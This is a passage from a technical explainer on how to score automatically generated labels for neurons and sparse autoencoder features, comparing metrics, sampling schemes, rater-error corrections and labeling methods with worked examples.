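The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by erasing the annotation from a random half, approximately, of the inputs that show the concept. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by adding the annotation to randomly chosen inputs until about twice as many have it. Both tests compute the score with the original and the damaged annotations, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The score counts as detecting the damage if it falls by more than 0.001. It passes if it detects the damage in over 90% of cases in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones.

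For the bridge unit, erasing half of the annotations leaves 50 annotated bridges, about 40 of which activate the unit. Adding 100 false annotations brings in about four images that happen to activate it.

| Score | Original annotations | Half erased | 100 false ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.420 |
| Recall | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.168 |
| F1 | 0.267 | 0.145 | 0.240 |
| IoU | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.136 |
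| Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| AUC | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.578 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.758 | 0.754 | 0.378 |
| AUPRC | 0.170 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Correlation | 0.346 | 0.244 | 0.243 |

Recall actually rises when the annotations get worse, and AUC hardly notices that half of the "bridges" are now fictitious.

The real units came from eight settings. Six used image networks: the final layer of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a hidden layer of another, the final layer and a hidden layer of a network that recognises places, and two sets of units trained to detect features of birds, such as wing colour. The other two used the outputs of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens. The table shows how often each score detected the damage, averaged over the eight settings.

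| Score | Detects missing annotations | Detects extra annotations | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
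| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Precision's 46% is due to chance. Erasing annotations at random leaves precision the same on average, but it rises for some units and falls for others, so it falls a little under half the time. On simulated units that match their concept perfectly, it never falls. Correlation passes only on a fair sample of inputs and fails with top-and-random sampling, which the next section covers.

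Hidden neurons have no known function, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one. This could favour IoU and F1, but correlation did at least as well as both on the same neurons, and the ranking of scores is similar for final-layer neurons, whose function is known.

The errors in real labels may not be random. Someone who writes "animal" for a dog neuron adds cats and horses, which resemble dogs more than a random image does. The researchers therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings. For the extra-labels test, they replaced each class with the smallest category containing it. For the missing-labels test, they replaced each broad category with its largest subclass. The five scores that had passed before all stayed above 90%. Recall still detected none of the broader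 labels. AUC rose from 17% with random additions to 52%, which was still far from passing.

### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

An ideal unit is active on exactly the inputs that show its concept, which make up a share b of all inputs (the base rate). Every score based on agreement starts at 1. If we add as many false annotations as there are true ones, the label and the unit disagree on a share b of all inputs, so accuracy falls by b. F1 falls to 2b/(b + 2b), which is two thirds whatever the base rate, and IoU falls to one half.

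A drop of b is easy to see when half of the inputs show the concept, but too small to notice when one in 10,000 does. AUC has the same problem, because it compares the false annotations with the huge number of inactive inputs. In the researchers' simulations, the extra annotations lowered AUC by 0.084 when one input in ten showed the concept, 0.008 at one in a hundred and 0.0008 at one in a thousand. The inverse AUC and the mean activation difference fail the other test because the inputs with erased annotations join a large group of inputs without the concept, and a few strong activations hardly change that group's average.

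The results on real units fit this explanation. Every bird feature appeared in at least 5% of the bird photographs, and AUC detected extra annotations for 100% of one set of bird units and 91% of the other. In the final layer of the ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, AUC detected them for 30% of units. Sparse autoencoder features are rarer still. In the largest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average feature is active on fewer than one token in 100,000.

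Oikarinen and colleagues say these results agree with the statistical rule that AUPRC suits rare positives and AUC doesn't. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that this rule is wrong as a general claim, and that papers often repeat it without a citation or cite sources that don't make it. The paper proves that AUC treats all false positives equally, while AUPRC gives more weight to those near the top of the ranking. Which is better depends on which mistakes matter to the user, not just on how rare the positives are.

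Their argument doesn't justify using AUC to test labels, because people use a label to predict where a unit will be active and so care what share of those predictions fail. In the bridge example, AUC measures the 100 false annotations against 9,500 inactive images, whereas AUPRC measures them against the 200 images that the label now picks out. Someone who reads "bridge" and expects an activation needs the second comparison. AUC remains a reasonable choice for a tester who only wants to know whether active inputs tend to fit the label better than inactive ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports an informal observation that correlation reflected the match between features and item attributes better than AUC did.

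### Neurons whose function is known

A score could detect damaged annotations and still be poor at picking the right label from a list. In a second test, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct labels they knew. These were mostly final-layer neurons, since a classifier's "goldfinch" output should respond to goldfinches. They scored every unit against every candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They again measured success by AUPRC, this time over the unit-label pairs. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pair outscored every incorrect one, and random guessing gets close to 0.

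Averaged over ten settings, correlation scored 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841, F1 and IoU both 0.814, precision 0.804, AUC 0.765 and recall 0.672. The small gap between F1 and precision probably reflects the choice of candidate labels rather than a fault in the first pair of tests. When the candidates were 1,000 separate ImageNet classes, recall scored 0.999, because the list contained no broader labels to choose by mistake. The researchers then added 400 broader categories, as both neurons and candidate labels, and recall fell to 0.083, while correlation fell only to 0.940. The second setting is closer to practice, because a language model that writes labels can make them arbitrarily broad.

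Cosine similarity came second overall, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can ruin its results. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the units in one bird network, cosine similarity's result fell from 0.899 to 0.044, and no other score changed. The added constant makes a unit look active everywhere, so cosine similarity matches it with concepts that are present nearly everywhere. A network can cancel such a constant in its next layer, so the constant carries no information about what the unit detects. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the mean first, so there is little reason to use cosine similarity instead.

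Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that final-layer neurons may also differ systematically from hidden ones. Only the final-layer neurons are trained to match named classes. The ranking of scores in this test is therefore weaker evidence than the failures in the first two tests, which follow mathematically from how rare the concepts are.

### What yes-or-no activations leave out

The scores that use activation strength tended to do better on neurons of known function than those that reduce each activation to active or inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is probably because the reduction discards information and no single threshold works well for every neuron.

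Unlike F1, correlation takes into account how strongly a unit activates. Suppose the bridge unit's activation is 10 on the 80 bridges that activate it and 1 on the 420 other images that activate it. The correlation between activation and annotation is then 0.87. If the activation is instead 1 on the bridges and 10 on the other images, the correlation is 0.02. F1 is 0.27 in both cases, because the same images activate the unit.

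But taking activation strength into account can also make a label look more accurate than it is. With a correlation of 0.87, "bridge" looks like an excellent description, yet 84% of the images that activate the unit show no bridge. The correlation is fine for someone who looks only at strong activations, but it misleads anyone who treats every activation as a sign of a bridge. Testers who publish a correlation should also publish the precision and recall at a stated threshold.

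A badly chosen threshold can stop F1 from detecting a label that is too narrow. In the final layer of the network that recognises places, F1 and IoU detected missing annotations for only 57% of neurons, although both passed the test on average across all settings. The likely cause is a threshold so high that only four or five images counted as active for each neuron. Recall's result in the same setting supports this explanation. It missed the damage in about 4% of cases, which is roughly the chance that removing half the annotations at random would leave all four or five active images annotated. When active images are so much scarcer than annotated ones, F1 is close to twice the precision, so like precision it cannot reliably detect missing annotations. Correlation, which needs no threshold, detected 99% of the damage there.

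### Neurons with several meanings, and neurons that need a context

The random damage in the two tests also resembles what happens with polysemantic and context-dependent units. Suppose the unit that responds to rivers and violins is active on 100 images of each. The label "river" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.50, as if someone had erased half of the annotations for "river or violin". Precision alone would not show that the label is too narrow.

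A context-dependent unit responds to a concept only in certain circumstances. Suppose a unit is active on the 40 birds in flight among 100 images of birds. The label "bird" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.40, so this is the extra-labels case, and raters who look only at activating images would approve the label. The feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" is another example. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that the procedure of Bills and colleagues, which depends heavily on recall, gives the label "stop" a high score for this feature. The paper also notes that measuring precision is extremely expensive when GPT-4 has to predict the activations, which helps explain why the bias towards recall persists.

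F1 is low for both units, 0.67 for "river" and 0.57 for "bird", but only precision and recall show what to fix. High precision with low recall means the unit needs a broader label or a second one, while low precision with high recall means the label needs a qualification such as "in flight". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that writes several labels for each unit. For one unit in GPT-2 XL, the labels covered quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Each of these would look too narrow if scored alone, even if the three together described the unit perfectly, so a tester should also score the combination, counting an input as a match if it fits any of the labels.

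Qualifications to a label are harder to find, because the dataset has to contain the concept outside its usual context. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the dataset, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score, and changing the formula wouldn't help. In an informal check, the researchers also had language models turn labels into text-matching rules. About half of the features they examined had nearly perfect labels, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The other labels were too broad, to varying degrees.

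Testers can also combine scores that have opposite weaknesses, as F1 does with precision and recall. In simulations, the harmonic mean of AUC and inverse AUC passed both tests, though each fails one on its own. Combining scores can also save money. Huang and colleagues didn't need a fully annotated dataset, because they measured precision on text that a model generated to fit the label, and recall on existing text. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which labels neurons in image networks, reports three scores separately. It measures a neuron's mean activation on generated images of the concept, how well activation separates those images from random ones, and how well activation correlates with a model's annotations of real photographs. The paper includes the second and third scores because a neuron that is active on everything would score high on the first.

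### What a passing score can miss

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. A score that fails them shouldn't be used alone, but a score that passes can still be high for a bad label if the inputs reveal the answer.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested a rule that ignores labels on data from Neuronpedia, a website that stores sparse autoencoder features with their labels and test examples. The rule predicted activity only on the middle token of every stored passage, yet its average correlation with the real activations was 0.73 across 500 features of GPT-2 small. It works because the site cuts each 17-token passage around its strongest activation, which puts the peak in the middle 91% of the time. On ordinary passages cut at random points, the best rule of this kind scored 0.015 on a smaller set of features. A commercial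 model given the labels scored 0.33 on the same test, and 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Shuffling is an easy way to check any score, because a score that stays almost as high with the wrong labels isn't measuring the labels.

A label with a perfect score may fit many other features equally well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that tests can't reveal this, because they check the label against one feature at a time. The overlap is a serious problem for someone who searches for "the bridge feature" and finds thirty, but it matters little to someone who only wants to know when a particular feature is active.

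None of these scores measures a unit's effect on the network's output. Huang and colleagues changed units' activations to test whether the units carry the labeled concept to the output, and found little or no such effect, even for the labels the explainer was most confident in. Oikarinen and colleagues consider leaving out effects on the output perhaps the most significant limitation of NeuronEval, and suggest that a unit may need two labels, one for what activates it and another for what it does to the output.

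## Choosing which inputs to check and correcting for judges' mistakes

A score such as F1 or correlation describes a label fairly only if someone has annotated every input or a representative sample. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of annotating every input. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $0.06 to pick out the images that show a given concept from a set of 15, or $0.004 per image. Their probing dataset, the ImageNet validation set, has 50,000 images, so getting three ratings of each would cost $600 for a single neuron and label. At that price, comparing five labeling methods on 200 neurons would cost $600,000.

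A small random sample takes much less work to check, but few of its images have anything to do with the label. In the bridge example, a random sample of 90 of the 10,000 images has a 40% chance of containing no bridge, in which case the tester can't compute precision, P(active | concept), or a correlation. Each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the images, so a sample of 90 misses a given class 91% of the time. The problem is worse for text: *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the share of texts that activate a given sparse autoencoder feature below 0.01%, so 1,000 random texts would usually include none that activate it.

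Testers therefore look where they expect to find something. This saves money, but it changes what the score measures unless they correct for it.

### The strongest activations plus a few random texts

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) scored labels by simulation. GPT-4 used a label to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score was how well these predictions correlated with the real activations. Random passages were hard to use because most neurons are rarely active on them. The researchers therefore also reported scores on "top-and-random" samples, which mix the most strongly activating passages with randomly drawn ones, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Scores were generally low, but were higher on these samples.

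Top-and-random sampling became standard for simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces bias, but testers use it because it gives steadier results from a few passages, and simulating hundreds of passages per feature takes a lot of compute.

The bridge unit shows the effect of this bias. Suppose a tester takes the five images that activate the unit most strongly, all of them bridges, and five random ones. Adding 100 false annotations makes the label too broad and lowers its precision from 0.80 to 0.42. But about 95% of the time, none of the five random images is among those 100, so the correlation on the ten images stays exactly the same. Correlation therefore detects extra annotations when computed on all inputs but usually misses them on a top-and-random sample.

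The sample can also hide the fact that a label is too narrow. If the unit responds ten times as strongly to bridges as to the other images that activate it, as in the earlier example, the top five images all show bridges. There is a 77% chance that the random five are all inactive images without a bridge. In that case, the correlation is 1, even though 84% of the images that activate the unit show no bridge.

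Huang and colleagues made the argument about broad labels with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If the test contains both years equally often, the label's precision is 0.50. The GPT-4 score used ten passages, five with top activations and five random. The top five all contain "2000", which the label covers, so the mistake shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share n of all passages contains "2001", the probability of this is

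1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n.

If n is one in a thousand, the tester has a 0.5% chance of noticing the mistake and would need about 700 random passages for a 50% chance of seeing "2001" at least once.

They solved this by starting from the label. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each in a sentence, so about half the sentences for this label should contain "2001". The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most of the invalid ones were for labels about spelling. Labels with high GPT-4 scores did far worse on this test, as a later section describes.

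Sampling from the label has its own bias, because the list gives both years equal weight. If "2000" is three times as common as "2001" in ordinary text, the label's precision on that text is 0.75. The test is very good at showing that a label covers inputs the neuron doesn't respond to, but its precision figure applies to the generated sentences and may differ from the precision on ordinary text.

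Bills and colleagues already knew that their labels had this fault. In their paper, they credit Leo Gao with finding the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

### Sorting activating from non-activating texts

Paulo and colleagues proposed a cheaper test called detection. A judge, usually a language model, reads the label and a mixture of texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. It gives one answer per text instead of one per token. In their main experiments, the mixture contained 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activations, and 100 non-activating ones. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 by detection and $18,700 by token-by-token simulation.

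Including weak activations corrects one fault of top-and-random sampling. The researchers found that labels written from only the strongest examples were less accurate on weaker ones, and a test on the strongest activations would not have shown this.

Detection is now widely used. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) gives the judge five activating texts and five random ones, and reports the share it sorts correctly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports an AUC instead. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) defines versions based on precision and recall, but uses accuracy in its applications because that is common practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) takes its detection scores from SAEBench. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls this set of tests the de facto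 standard for sparse autoencoders.

According to Paulo and colleagues, detection measures both precision and recall because it includes non-activating texts. But activating texts are far more common in the test than in ordinary text, so precision in the test can be very different from precision in use. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of activating texts and 10% of non-activating ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its rates of correct answers on the two kinds of text, is 90%. If the feature is active in 0.1% of a million texts, the judge would accept about 900 activating texts and 99,900 non-activating ones, so its precision would be about 0.9%.

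| | Judge says the label fits | Judge says it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |

The judge accepts 100,800 texts, but only 900 of them activate the feature, so precision is 0.9%. In a test with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, the judge would accept 90 of the activating texts and 10 of the others, so precision would appear to be 90%.

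A tester can convert one figure into the other, because running the network shows how often the feature is active. Write r for the share of texts that activate the feature, s for the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and t for the share of non-activating texts that it accepts. Then

precision = rs / (rs + (1 − r)t) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999) = 0.009.

Measuring t is hard because it has to be tiny. For precision to reach 50% here, the judge could accept only about one in 1,100 of the non-activating texts, and a hundred random texts are too few to confirm a rate that low. A judge that accepts 3% of non-activating texts has about a 5% chance of accepting none of the hundred, yet its precision can't be much above 3%. Even a perfect detection score therefore doesn't rule out a very broad label. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* uses only five random texts, and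 a judge that accepts 10% of non-activating texts would get all five right 59% of the time.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) acknowledges this bias in detection, where slightly broad labels score high and narrow ones score low. It pairs detection with a test that has the opposite bias, in which a model writes texts from the label.

Agreement with human ratings doesn't prove that a score is accurate either. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well labels described the texts they saw, and found that these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.60 with simulation scores. But rating labels this way resembles checking recall, P(concept | active), and gives little information about how many other texts the label covers.

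### Near misses

Random texts rarely test a label because most are unrelated to it. A near miss is an input that fits the label, or almost fits it, but does not activate the unit. For the feature that is active on "stop" only after words such as "don't", the near misses for the label "stop" are texts that contain "stop" in other contexts.

Suppose 1,000 texts in a million activate this feature and another 4,000 contain "stop" without activating it. The label "stop" then has a precision of 0.20. A random sample of 100 non-activating texts contains none of the 4,000 about 67% of the time, and in those cases a careful judge gets a perfect detection score. If the tester instead draws the 100 texts from the 4,000 near misses, the judge accepts all of them and balanced accuracy falls to 50%.

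The research group EleutherAI called random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision" in a July 2024 post on its early detection experiments. It looked for near misses among texts that activate similar features, meaning those the decoder uses in nearly the same way to rebuild the network's activations. The group left those results in an appendix because its method didn't fully account for features that are active together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same idea for a second, harder test, in which the judge sees up to 50 texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested, in addition to the usual 50 random inactive texts.

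Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use sentence similarity to find counterexamples. They argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and ignore polysemanticity, and that close negative sentences are better at proving such labels wrong. They also refine labels step by step with a tree search and write each label as a set of components, and they report that both changes improve the labels. They also find that the closer negatives expose biases in existing labeling methods.

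*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a stricter comparison between pairs of similar features. The judge sees one text that activates only the feature under test and one that activates only the other feature, and picks the one that fits the label better. A label that describes both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection. The paper doesn't try this test with a judge.

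Writing new texts from the label also turns up counterexamples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Texts written from this label did not activate the feature, while texts about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. This label could still do well on detection, since it probably fits the Dart texts and few random ones. However, a label can fail such a test for more than one reason. EleutherAI found that many labels produced no activating sentences, and couldn't tell whether the labels lacked necessary context or the model that wrote the sentences was at fault.

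The right near misses depend on what else the unit might be responding to. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) argues that when certain words regularly accompany reasoning, a sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for the words. Someone who suspects this of a "reasoning" feature needs to check it on non-reasoning text that contains phrases such as "let us" and "therefore", and on reasoning that doesn't contain them.

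Near misses can show that a label is too broad, but not by how much. If only ten texts in the million contained "stop" without activating the feature, the label's precision would be 99%, even though the judge would accept every near miss. A tester can make almost any label fail by choosing close enough negatives, so scores from different sets of near misses are not comparable. To estimate precision, the tester has to know how common the near misses are and weight them accordingly.

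### Oversampling and weighting back

Oikarinen and colleagues do this weighting systematically with importance sampling. The tester chooses informative inputs far more often than others, then weights each chosen input in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen.

They apply it to correlation, which is the average over all images of activation times annotation, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. For the bridge unit, with activations reduced to 0 or 1, the product is about 43 for each of the 80 bridge images that activate the unit, and about 0.02 for each of the 9,480 images that have no bridge and don't activate it. Almost all of the correlation comes from those 80 images, but a random sample of 90 would usually contain one of them or none.

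A standard result in statistics says that the estimate varies least if the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the size of its product. For the bridge unit, about 89% of draws would then go to the 80 active bridges. Nobody can do this exactly, because the products depend on the annotations that the tester is trying to buy. The researchers therefore use a free guess from SigLIP, the image-text model. Write a′ for an image's activation and s′ for SigLIP's guess, both standardised as above. The probability d of drawing image i is

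dᵢ ∝ |a′ᵢ × s′ᵢ + 0.001|,

where the small constant is there to give every image some chance. Each drawn image then gets the weight 1/(N × dᵢ), where N is the number of images in the dataset. An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample counts one fiftieth as much. The researchers use these weights to estimate the mean of the annotations, then their standard deviation, and finally the correlation.

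A simpler version shows how the weights work. Suppose 100 images in a dataset of 10,000 show bridges, and an image-text model marks 293 images as bridges, including 95 of those 100. The tester draws 45 of the marked images and 45 of the other 9,707. About 15 of the sampled images will show bridges, or roughly 16%, compared with 1% of the dataset. But each marked image in the sample represents 6.5 images (293/45) and each of the others represents 216 (9,707/45), so the weighted estimate is just under 1%.

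Wrong guesses from SigLIP don't bias the estimate, because the weights are correct on average whatever the guesses were, but poor guesses do make individual estimates erratic. In the simple version, there is about a 2% chance of drawing one of the five bridges that SigLIP missed. That one image would then count as 216 bridges and triple the estimated number. A tester should therefore look at the inputs with the largest weights before trusting the result.

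Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method on neurons whose labels were ImageNet classes or broader categories, so they could compare each estimate with the correlation on the fully annotated dataset. Importance sampling needed about one thirtieth as many images as uniform sampling for a similar error. The reduction was about the same in a simulation with correct annotations and in a test with paid raters. The test with raters covered only five neurons, chosen for clear concepts such as "lizard". SigLIP probably recognises lizards well, so the reduction may be smaller for concepts it recognises poorly.

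Where no such model is available, the researchers suggest drawing images in proportion to the square of the standardised activation, plus a small constant. This did worse than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling. Like top-and-random sampling, the method favours strong activations, but its weights correct for this in the final score.

### Raters who are wrong 13% of the time

The same test gave an estimate of how often paid raters make mistakes. Nine people rated each of 300 images, and 13% of their ratings disagreed with the ImageNet annotations. The researchers had accepted only raters with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

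When a concept is rare, an error rate of 13% can make most "yes" ratings wrong. Suppose one rater checks all 10,000 images for bridges and has a 13% chance of being wrong about each. The rater says "yes" to 87 of the 100 bridges and to 1,287 of the 9,900 other images, so only 87 of the 1,374 "yes" ratings, or 6%, are right. If the mistakes are unrelated to the unit's activations, the measured precision of the label "bridge" falls from 0.80 to 0.09, and the correlation falls from 0.35 to 0.07.

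Asking more people helps, but a majority vote is a poor way to combine their answers because it doesn't account for how rare bridges are among the images. With three raters per image, the majority says "yes" to about 95 of the bridges and 458 other images, so 83% of the images marked as bridges still don't show one.

Oikarinen and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take this into account. Let b be the probability, before anyone has rated the image, that it shows the concept (the prior), and let e be the raters' error rate. Suppose y raters say "yes" and n say "no". If the image shows the concept, a given set of such answers has probability (1 − e)^y × e^n, because y raters were right and n were wrong. If it doesn't, the probability is e^y × (1 − e)^n. The probability that the image shows the concept is therefore

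P(concept | ratings) = b(1 − e)^y e^n / [b(1 − e)^y e^n + (1 − b)e^y (1 − e)^n].

The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability that the concept is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

odds after rating = b/(1 − b) × ((1 − e)/e)^(y − n).

With e at 0.13, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. One "yes" and one "no" cancel out. The prior odds of a bridge are 1 to 99, which gives these results:

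| Ratings | Probability of a bridge |
|---|---|
| One "yes" | 6% |
| Two "yes", one "no" | 6% |
| Two "yes" | 31% |
| Three "yes" | 75% |
| Four "yes" | 95% |

Two "yes" ratings out of three are no stronger evidence than a single "yes" rating. The researchers put the resulting probability into the concept vector instead of rounding it to yes or no, so an image with two "yes" ratings out of three gets a value of 0.31 for "bridge".

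The formula assumes that false alarms and misses are equally common. If raters report a bridge in 2% of the images without one and miss 20% of the actual bridges, a single "yes" is right 29% of the time instead of 6%. For rare concepts, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the overall error rate, so it is worth measuring separately.

Bayes' rule also needs a prior. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a uniform prior of 1% for every image, and a separate prior for each image from SigLIP, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. With SigLIP's priors, they reached a given accuracy at about one fifth of the cost of the other methods. With the uniform prior, Bayes' rule did about as well as a majority vote, or slightly better when there were many ratings. Most of the saving therefore comes from SigLIP's information about each image.

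That information can outweigh the raters' answers. If SigLIP gives an image the maximum prior of 99.9% and two raters both say "no", the formula still gives a 96% probability that the concept is present. If SigLIP gives the minimum prior and both raters say "yes", the result is 4%. The study that followed used two raters per image, so their answers couldn't reverse an extreme SigLIP prior.

### Five labeling methods compared

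The researchers used both corrections to compare methods for labeling neurons in two image networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They took 100 random neurons from a late layer of each network and labeled each neuron with five methods, which gave 1,000 labels. Two raters checked 90 images per label because, with the uniform prior, this gave better results for most budgets than having more raters check fewer images. Testing cost $0.72 per label and $720 for the whole study.

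They estimate that without the two corrections, the study would have cost $108,000 instead of $720 for similar accuracy, though not for annotating every image. This 150-fold saving combines a thirtyfold saving on images with a fivefold saving on ratings. Without SigLIP's priors, the overall saving would be closer to thirtyfold.

CLIP-Dissect, described earlier, picks a word using CLIP. INVERT picks a class or broader category from the dataset by AUC. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) has language models describe the images that activate a neuron most strongly. MAIA is a language-model agent that can also generate and edit images to test its guesses. Linear Explanations normally describes a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but the researchers tested a version that is limited to one concept and finds its labels with SigLIP's annotations. The table gives the average correlation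 between labels and activations, with standard errors for the uniform prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, uniform prior | Transformer, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | Transformer, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.151 ± 0.018 | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 ± 0.013 | 0.123 ± 0.016 | 0.182 | 0.186 |
| DnD | 0.158 ± 0.013 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 0.166 | 0.090 |
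| INVERT | 0.126 ± 0.009 | 0.077 ± 0.016 | 0.164 | 0.121 |
| MAIA | 0.122 ± 0.013 | 0.094 ± 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations has the highest average in every column, and Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that it is clearly the best method. However, the columns with SigLIP's priors are not a neutral test of labels that SigLIP helped to choose. The uniform-prior columns are fairer, and in them Linear Explanations leads the second-best method by only 0.02 for the ResNet and 0.03 for the transformer. These leads are a little more than one standard error of the difference if we treat the averages as independent. Because all five methods labeled the same neurons, comparing them neuron by neuron might distinguish them more clearly.

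The researchers also take the results as support for automatic scoring with SigLIP, because it ranked the methods in nearly the same order. With the uniform prior, the order is identical for the transformer, but for the ResNet, DnD rises from fourth place to second. The results reasonably support using SigLIP to screen methods, though the comparison covers only five methods and SigLIP also chose which images the raters saw.

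The low scores of DnD and MAIA are more surprising, since both can write detailed descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that these methods focus on the strongest activations, so their labels are too specific for the weaker ones, and that the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron. Linear Explanations instead fits the whole range of activations. The methods based on language models might do better on sparse autoencoder features, where the strongest examples should be more representative.

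Even the best labels had low correlations, probably in part because rater error lowers correlation for every method. The raters were also not experts. In one task, they were asked for images of a "ground beetle" and advised to do an image search if they didn't know the term, so the study may have favoured simple labels over accurate technical ones.

### Whether model judges make independent mistakes

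Using a language model to rate texts costs far less than using people. The same formula can combine votes from three models, but only if their mistakes are independent, because it multiplies the odds once for each vote. If the three models always make the same mistakes, three "yes" votes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability of a bridge stays at 6% instead of rising to 75%.

Partly dependent mistakes weaken the evidence from judges' agreement nearly as much as fully dependent ones. Suppose that 3% of the images without a bridge fool every judge, perhaps because they show piers or aqueducts. The judges make the rest of their mistakes independently, and each is still wrong on 13% of images. If three judges say "yes", the chance that the image shows a bridge is then 18%. Adding more judges doesn't help, because the same images fool them too.

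Published comparisons of model judges don't establish whether different judges make the same mistakes. Paulo and colleagues found that detection scores from Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar distributions, but this doesn't show whether the two judges were wrong about the same texts. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two models from different developers judge each other's labels, so neither judges its own, but both may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text.

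Some mistakes by model judges are systematic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a human check of 100 cases in which a model judge gave a proposed label a score of zero for how well it matched a reference label. The judge was wrong in 11% of them because it treated slight differences in wording as real disagreements. Asking the same judge again would probably produce many of the same errors. In 43.5% of the cases, the reference label itself was at fault, which adding more judges would not fix. The check covered only zero scores, so it doesn't measure the judge's overall error rate or how often it approved a bad match.

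Human raters can share mistakes too. Oikarinen and colleagues assume that errors fall on images at random, but a picture of a different beetle will mislead many people who are looking for ground beetles. Raters are most likely to share mistakes on near misses like this, and a test for broad labels depends most on those images. The formula is even harder to justify for model judges, particularly for repeated answers from one model.

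A tester can measure how much the judges' mistakes depend on each other by using texts that people have annotated carefully. Suppose two model judges each wrongly accept 50 of 500 texts that don't fit the label. If their mistakes were independent, they would both accept about five of the same texts. If they both accept 30, the second judge repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms. Suppose the second judge also accepts 90% of the texts that do fit, whether or not the first one accepts them. When the first judge has accepted a text, acceptance by the second then multiplies the odds that the text fits by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The formula for independent judges would multiply those odds by 9.

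## Setting an activation threshold and stating an error margin

When a labeled neuron is active, people usually want to know how likely the label is to be wrong about that input. Dalal and colleagues proposed attaching an "error margin" to each label for this purpose. But their margins don't give the probability that a detection is wrong, and for rare concepts the two differ greatly.

### How Dalal and colleagues compute the margin

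The method uses the scene classifier and the Google image searches described earlier. For each neuron, the researchers took the three labels with the highest coverage. A label's target images are the results of searching for it, and its non-target images are the results of searching for other labels.

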